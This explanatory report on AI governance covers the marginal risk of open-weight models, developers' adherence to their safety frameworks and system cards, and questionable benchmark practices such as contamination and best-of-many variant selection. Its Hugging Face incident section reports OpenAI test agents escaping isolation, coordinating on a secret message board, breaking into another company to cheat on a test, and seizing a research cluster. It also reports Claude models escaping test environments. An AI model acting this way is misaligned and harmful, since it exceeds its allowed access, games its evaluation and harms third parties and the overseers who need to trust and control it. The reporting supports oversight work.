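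Open models also have practical advantages. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. When staff at Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, they first tried advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, but the models' safeguards misclassified their work as an attack, so they used open models instead.

### Measuring the added risk

An open language model can give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but so can a web search. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue for assessing a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing tools or closed models. They propose six steps for doing this, and one of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software.

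| Step | What the analyst has to establish | What they found for vulnerability detection in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or states could search for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much danger there is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need to find only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
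| 4. Marginal risk | Evidence that open models make things worse | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences can keep up | Defenders can use AI to test more code and analyse malware |
| 6. Assumptions | What would change the conclusion | Defenders must keep better access to the tools, and use them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people. Users can fine-tune open image generators to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop. There had already been victims, and plausible defences were hard to find.

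The evidence on hacking has changed since 2024, especially at the fourth step. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, an open model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

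Neither finding completes the fourth step. CrowdStrike's finding does not show that the hackers would have failed with other tools, and the Firefox result needs to be compared with what skilled people or closed models could do for the same money. But together they make the low estimate from 2024 a poor basis for a release decision today.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their framework to seven earlier studies of dangers including phishing, disinformation, biological weapons and voice-cloning scams. They judged six of the seven incomplete. The studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why people drew different conclusions from them. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be right, though it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society.

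They also acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### The case for withholding some models

In one of the seven studies, Seger and colleagues made the best-known case for keeping some weights private. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, but they worried about future models that could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

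When programmers publish ordinary software, defenders tend to gain more than attackers, because many people can find the flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues give four reasons to expect the balance to tip towards attackers as AI models become more capable:

1. Attackers can strip out a model's safeguards and fine-tune it to add dangerous abilities.
2. Access to the model teaches them about weaknesses that they would not easily have found otherwise.
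3. Researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's safety flaws, and often have no straightforward way to fix them.
4. Fixes may never reach the many products that other companies have built on the model.

They recommend that developers assess what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and begin with more limited access if the danger is too great. The alternatives include staged release and structured access, in which researchers and auditors get deeper access than ordinary users without receiving a copy of the model. As with GPT-2, however, the developer usually decides who gets access. They also suggest democratic oversight of how companies develop and govern AI, as another way to spread control over it more widely, which is one of the aims of open release. They expect that some models will become safe to open later, as society gets better at coping with the risks.

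The two papers disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues want proof of added harm before anyone concludes that open models are more dangerous, while Seger and colleagues want a rigorous assessment before a highly capable model is published. Release is irreversible, but a developer that waits can still publish later, which favours caution where the possible harm is extreme. While it waits, though, the public goes without the benefits, and gains little safety if another developer publishes a similar model.

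The argument resumed in July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

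Anthropic did not sign. Days later, it published a response in which Dario Amodei also opposed a ban, which he thought would do nothing to stop criminals. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argued that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

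The benefits and harms of open weights are more evenly balanced in hacking, because the same model can find a flaw for someone who wants to fix it and for someone who wants to exploit it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox study supports him, since the attacks worked in the time between a fix and its delivery, but Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's signatories. Open weights may well help expert defenders and harm everyone who is slow to update.

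### Small increases that add up

A further problem with a standard based on marginal risk is that small increases can accumulate if developers compare each release only with what is already available. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 3% to the expected harm from misuse, and each new model adds 2%. Every release passes, but after twenty of them the expected harm is about 49% higher than at the start.

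The increases don't necessarily accumulate, because some models add nothing and defences may improve between releases, which is why the fifth step matters. But someone has to check the total, and a developer that assesses only its own model has no reason to do so.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test has a moving baseline, which lets total risk rise gradually. One remedy is to fix the baseline, as OpenAI does in its threshold for biological weapons, which compares models with the tools of 2021. But once one dangerous model is freely available, a fixed baseline would block equivalent models even where withholding them protected nobody. A developer needs the moving baseline to judge whether holding back its own model would help, and the field as a whole needs the fixed one to judge when everyone should stop releasing weights.

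### What developers test before they publish

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, which is the kind of test Seger and colleagues had asked for. The company reported that even this version fell short of its High threshold. This is the right kind of test for open weights, because refusals offer little protection against a user who can remove them. But OpenAI could test only the methods it knew in 2025, and people who have the weights can keep trying better ones indefinitely.

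OpenAI also released the weights of a model well behind its best. The larger version of gpt-oss scores 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released as a hosted model two days later, scores 150.

Z.ai published less about GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, on safeguards, or on whether outsiders could hijack the model while it worked. In CAISI's own tests, described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models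 did. CAISI left the model's own safeguards in place, so users who remove them could get more help than these results suggest.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks and give only selected security partners access until then. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. The company also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights. This was another staged release, but two weeks is a short time to repair those weaknesses.

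By November 2026 other Chinese developers had gone further. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship. Removing an ability is more promising than training a model to refuse, because users can't recover the ability simply by switching off the refusals. But it may not work very well. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from its data, yet its model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. This may be because much of the skill comes from a general ability to write and understand code.

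The change in behaviour looks like an emerging norm, but it could also be a response to an expected export ban. In October China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Companies that expect such a ban would weaken their models regardless of what they thought their competitors would do.

### How far open models lag behind

Several organisations have measured how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

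| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available each day from January to May | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

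Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag in May would be six months. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers put more work into the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

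The figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, apply only to hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released in 2025. It isn't certain that the gap is still narrowing, because Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of the new range of four to seven months, though it comes from different tests.

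A short lag between closed and open models weakens any rule that only closed developers follow. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could download a comparable model without those restrictions by about April 2027. That date is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed ones made in the spring of 2026. Open models might also save attackers money. AISI estimated that a long run of its network test cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

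Closed developers have some influence over the lag. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If he is right, restricting access to a closed model also slows the open models that follow it, because developers need to query a model to distil it.

A rule that covered only closed models would still give defenders some time to prepare. If they get early access to a new model, a few months may be enough to find and repair many of the flaws it could exploit. A few months would be far too short for biology if Amodei is right that a defence against a new virus takes years.

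## Whether developers keep to the release rules they state

Rules for closed models give defenders extra time only if the developers of those models follow them. The second of the four tests for a norm is whether most developers follow it, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Since 2023 the leading companies have made two sets of promises to governments, and several groups have scored them on these promises or on the companies' own policies. The scores mostly reflect what companies have published, because outsiders can check little of what they have done.

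### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the commitments, which include having staff and outsiders probe models for dangers, guarding unreleased weights against theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, but the September text changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

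The second set, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is closer to a release rule. Sixteen companies signed it, and four joined later. According to the passages quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The law firm Freshfields noted that they agreed to publish details of the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

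That deadline is the easiest part to check. When it arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had fallen short of some part of the promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the companies that have published a framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By late 2025, the list included twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The study of Chinese policies counts eight failures, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung. Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

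Twelve out of twenty is a majority, but a small one for a promise that a company could keep by publishing a document.

### What the scores measure

Other studies look at more than the deadline. Wang and colleagues scored companies against the White House commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the non-profit SaferAI, graded the text of the published frameworks, and METR compared which elements the frameworks contain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked a panel to grade companies' safety practices as a whole.

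| Who scored | Companies | Material | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, Brown and Harvard | 16 that signed the White House commitments | The companies' own public documents to the end of 2024 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | OpenAI 83%, average 53%, Apple 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI | 12 with frameworks | The frameworks alone | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100% | Anthropic 34%, median 18%, Cohere 8% |
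| METR | 12 with frameworks | The frameworks, as of December 2025 | Presence or absence of nine elements | Between 7 and 12 companies include each element |
| Wan and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities | 13 developers | Reports from the companies, or public information where a company sent none | 100 indicators | IBM 95, average 41, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Seven experts for the Future of Life Institute | 9 developers | Public material and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 | Letter grades, based on 37 indicators | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

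Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether companies keep their commitments. They took 30 phrases from the commitments, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and looked for company documents that would justify a yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 76% of them. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a general promise to protect children.

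Companies averaged 53% overall, but scores varied widely from promise to promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the US government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting unreleased weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) Companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%, partly because many of those that make no images or audio got full marks without doing anything.

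Companies therefore scored well where compliance was a small burden, so their high scores are weak evidence of a norm. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of their commitments, since the public record doesn't show this.

A company that scored zero in their study may still have acted, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. This matters most for security, because a company with strict controls has good reasons not to describe them in detail. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had not promised to publish evidence.

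Stelling and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they judge each framework as written. A company that makes detailed promises and ignores them would do well in their review. They acknowledge this and add that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell such a company from one with sound practices but sparse documents.

Their review is more useful for explaining why it is so hard to judge whether companies keep to their own rules. Many frameworks say only that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and without a stated limit, nobody can tell whether a company has exceeded it. Better frameworks seem feasible, since one that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The third-place result of G42, an AI company,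 deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies scored in earlier years also did worse, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, and some stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. General transparency also reveals little about release rules, since IBM earned the top score, 95 out of 100, without having a framework for severe risks.

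The Future of Life Institute tried to fill gaps in the public record with a survey, but the answers still come from the companies. Its grades by subject follow the same pattern as the other studies. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, while no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of much more capable systems. The top companies also differ only modestly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives average scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, where a B is worth 3.

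### Rules that change before they bind

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. Any later score that measures these companies' conduct against their current policies will not reflect those changes, so a company that drops a demanding promise may appear to conform better than one that leaves it in place and occasionally breaks it.

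xAI's framework is a clear example. As Stelling and colleagues note, a draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework appeared in August without them. xAI broke no final rule by releasing the model, since a draft doesn't bind anyone, but the thresholds disappeared just as they would have begun to matter.

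A developer may have good reason to revise its rules, such as learning that a threshold measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard doesn't work. Stelling and colleagues propose that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a correction from a weakening. Scorers could also grade each release against the rules in force when the company began training the model, so that the company couldn't improve its grade by revising the rules later.

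### Models released without a safety report

A missing safety report is easier to establish than most breaches, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a violation of promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google later published a report, which a governance expert called meagre. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller report "once per model family". The expert objected that a version adapted for a particular purpose, such as coding, can behave quite differently from the original model.

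When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That explanation would not apply to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, an online post, argues that it was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and hacking. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released the same day, but none for Pro. According to the post, OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. OpenAI may have regarded the Thinking card as covering both models, but a card for the weaker version can't show that the stronger one falls below a threshold.

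xAI released Grok 4 without any system card, although its framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company claimed to have tested the model internally. If so, it may have followed its rule on testing and broken its rule on disclosure. Readers had no means of checking.

These cases are evidence both for and against a norm. Critics treated the missing reports as breaches, which people rarely do unless they expect a practice to be followed. Google and OpenAI disputed which models count as new or as frontier models, rather than the rule that a new model needs a safety report. Such flexible terms make the rule easy to follow. The consequences of a breach were also small, since the White House commitments carried no penalties and the main sanction was bad publicity.

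In September 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra releases, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that this may have broken state law, which allows fines when a large developer violates its own framework. The allegation is unproven. OpenAI did publish a large amount about Astra, but that does not rule out its having omitted particular documents it promised.

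A system card published on time may still contain less than earlier ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. An index that records only whether a card exists would give both companies the top score despite these declines.

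### The Hugging Face incident

Most of these promises take effect when a developer releases a model, but the harm in July 2026 came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was measuring the hacking skills of several models, and the main one was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that it never intended to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and began searching other companies' systems for help with their test. They broke into Hugging Face and obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data.

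The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They continued because they had inferred from public documents that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

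OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the affected system without realising what the messages meant. OpenAI then restarted the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until four days later.

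METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Their analysis focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June, and the following week, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained control of a research cluster. The two groups could therefore check OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved during the attack, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for much of what the company itself did.

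The incident exposes a gap in release rules. A developer could publish a framework, invite outside testers and write an excellent system card for every product, and its unreleased models could still attack another company. The Seoul commitments cover risks during training only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests to find out what the models could do. That justified switching off refusals, since testers learn little about a model's hacking skills if it refuses to hack. It did not justify switching off monitoring, which can stop an attack on a third party without hiding the model's abilities. OpenAI already had safeguards on its released products that would have flagged the incident as unsafe, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but it had not applied them to the models in these tests.

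The problem is not limited to OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had escaped their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's safety law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for this kind of behaviour.

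### Common practices and varying ones

Publishing a framework is now normal among the large American developers but less so elsewhere. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had published a framework by mid-2026. A system card is also standard for a major release, at least for the main version of a model, so developers are criticized for omitting one.

The frameworks are most alike in what they cover after a model's release. All twelve that METR compared include safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight, and a plan for updating the policy, and eleven include measures to protect the weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Those counts date from December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, so fewer companies may now have a firm commitment to halt. Only seven developers say in their frameworks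 that they will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties evaluate a model before deployment. None of the nine elements in METR's comparison is a minimum period for these tests, so each developer decides how long testers get. A tester with a few days can run a prepared set of questions, but investigating an unexpected result usually takes longer, and the model may be on sale before the tester finishes.

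## What counts as methodological misconduct in foundation-model research

A developer that publishes every safety document it promised can still mislead readers about what its model can do, for example by testing many versions and reporting only the best score, or by training the model on the test questions. Biomedical researchers have an official definition that separates misconduct from poor practice, but it is hard to apply to foundation models because it relies on accepted practices, which foundation-model research mostly lacks.

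### The federal definition

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the rules for biomedical and behavioural research that it funds through the Public Health Service. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised those rules for the first time since 2005. Research misconduct can take three forms:

- Fabrication is inventing data or results and then recording or reporting them.
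- Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data or results, so that the research record is inaccurate.
- Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, processes, results or words without giving them proper credit.

Honest error and differences of opinion don't count as research misconduct. To make a finding, an institution must also show that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Institutions must apply the revised rule to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026. The eCFR, the government's regularly updated online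 edition of federal regulations, listed the same requirements in August 2026.

Most foundation-model research falls outside this rule. It covers only work connected to Public Health Service funding, and it defines research as the study of biological causes, diseases, treatments and related matters. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic computer science in the United States, has its own rule with the same three offences. That rule doesn't cover research a company pays for itself.

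A university or company could still adopt the federal definition voluntarily, but it would then have to decide what the field's accepted practices are. HHS counts its own rules, those of its funding bodies, and the professional codes and norms commonly accepted by the researchers and institutions it funds. A biologist who deletes inconvenient measurements clearly departs from such norms. Suppose an AI researcher tests a model with 20 prompts and reports only the best score. Omitting the other 19 results could count as falsification, since it gives readers an inaccurate picture. But if most of the field does the same, the researcher hasn't departed from accepted practice, and a committee can't make a finding of misconduct even if the researcher admits everything.

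Researchers use the term "questionable research practice" for conduct that falls short of formal misconduct but makes results misleading. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) catalogues more than 40 such practices, with an emphasis on how researchers test language models. Many involve contaminated tests or selective reporting. Undisclosed interests and experiments on people without their consent raise different problems, because the reported results can still be accurate.

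### Test questions in training data

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. If a model's training data includes the questions, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Contamination often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people discuss and copy published benchmarks.

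Near-copies of the test can have a similar effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The questions are supposed to be new because visitors write them, but 7.3% of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

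They then trained a small model three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in its training data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

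The model's win rate more than doubled, while its score on the general exam fell slightly. In a reply published by Arena, the site's operators objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena scores would rise by as much. They are right about the size of the effect, but the contrast between the two tests is still good evidence that training on material like a test can raise a model's score without making it better in general.

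Accidental contamination is honest error. It becomes a questionable practice when a developer knows about the problem and reports the score without a warning. Deliberately training on the answers and presenting the result as a fair test would fit the definition of falsification. It would probably also count as a departure from accepted practice, since a benchmark is only meaningful if the model hasn't been trained on the answers. Deliberate contamination is difficult to prove because most developers keep their training data private. A careful developer can replace the questions, as OpenAI did when it suspected that GPT-6 Astra had seen material from a hacking test.

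### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues' main finding concerned selective reporting. They combined several sources covering about 2 million Arena battles (comparisons between two models) and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to identify which companies were testing unreleased models under anonymous names. Meta had tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

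A company that tests many variants can publish the one with the highest score. Even if every variant is equally good, that score will be too high on average, because the winner probably had good luck with the voters. Suppose each measured score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores then exceeds the true score by an average of σ × n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)^(n−1)dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For 27 variants this is about 2.0σ. If σ is 10 points, the company gains about 20 points on average without improving anything.

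Noise of 10 points is realistic for an Arena score. Arena's scale resembles the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. If a model plays evenly matched opponents with known ratings and there are no ties, the standard error of its score after v votes is roughly 347/√v points. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena collects before it treats a score as stable, the standard error is about 11 points. The table shows the average gain from luck alone under these assumptions.

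| Equally good variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site by entering two copies of one model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

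Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because choosing the higher of two scores is misleading when the difference between them is noise.

The operators had a stronger objection to the study's simulation, in which testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. They pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the size of the gain. Elsewhere, the study gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't come from the same spread, since the gain should grow with the number of variants. Under a normal distribution, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

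Arena put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. It added that the gain shrinks as visitors vote on the released model. If a score combines 1,000 votes from testing with 2,000 new ones, for example, only a third of the initial gain remains. The distortion is therefore probably much smaller than 100 points and partly temporary. But companies announce their rankings at launch, when the gain is largest, and the experiment with identical copies suggests that even 17 points can change a model's rank by several places.

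The operators also argued that private testing helps companies find their best models, which benefits users. This is partly true. If the variants' real quality and the noise in their scores each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be luck. Readers who see only the winning score can't tell how much of it is luck.

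### Whether private testing broke a rule

Singh and colleagues described private testing of many variants as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The study disclosed that Cohere employs several of the researchers and enters models on the leaderboard, and said that Cohere had begun private testing only to measure the effect of such testing.

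Both sides are partly right about disclosure. LMArena's earlier policy, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, openly allowed companies to test unreleased models under anonymous names. But in its reply to the study, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy hadn't made this clear. It does so in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

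Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Arena's first response on his blog. The operators said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, a policy they designed to stop companies from simply reporting their highest test score. As Willison objected, this still lets companies choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

Testing many variants in private is also common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 of public ones. A committee using the federal definition would struggle to call this a significant departure from accepted practice, because the operators allowed it and advertised how often it happened. Publishing the best-scoring variant without saying how many were tested is best described as a questionable practice, though the operators would dispute even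 that.

Llama 4 comes closer to falsification for a separate reason. The experimental version of Maverick that Meta submitted to the leaderboard was different from the downloadable one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. They also said Meta's reading of their policy didn't match what they expected of providers, so there was at least some expectation that Meta could have breached. But they then changed the policy to prevent such confusion, which would help Meta argue that the old one was unclear.

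The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If the team hid this to suggest that one model had achieved all the scores, that would be intentional falsification. LeCun made the remarks while leaving Meta to start his own company, and his account can't replace an investigation with access to the team's records.

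### Undisclosed funding and privileged access

A benchmark can be misleading even when a developer reports every score. If one company has seen the questions, or has much more data about them than its competitors, readers who don't know this may mistake its advantage for greater ability.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On their busiest days, Google's and OpenAI's top models appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the model from Reka, a smaller company. Providers that host their own models also receive every prompt users send to those models, whereas providers that rely on another host may have to request a 20% sample from the site's operators.

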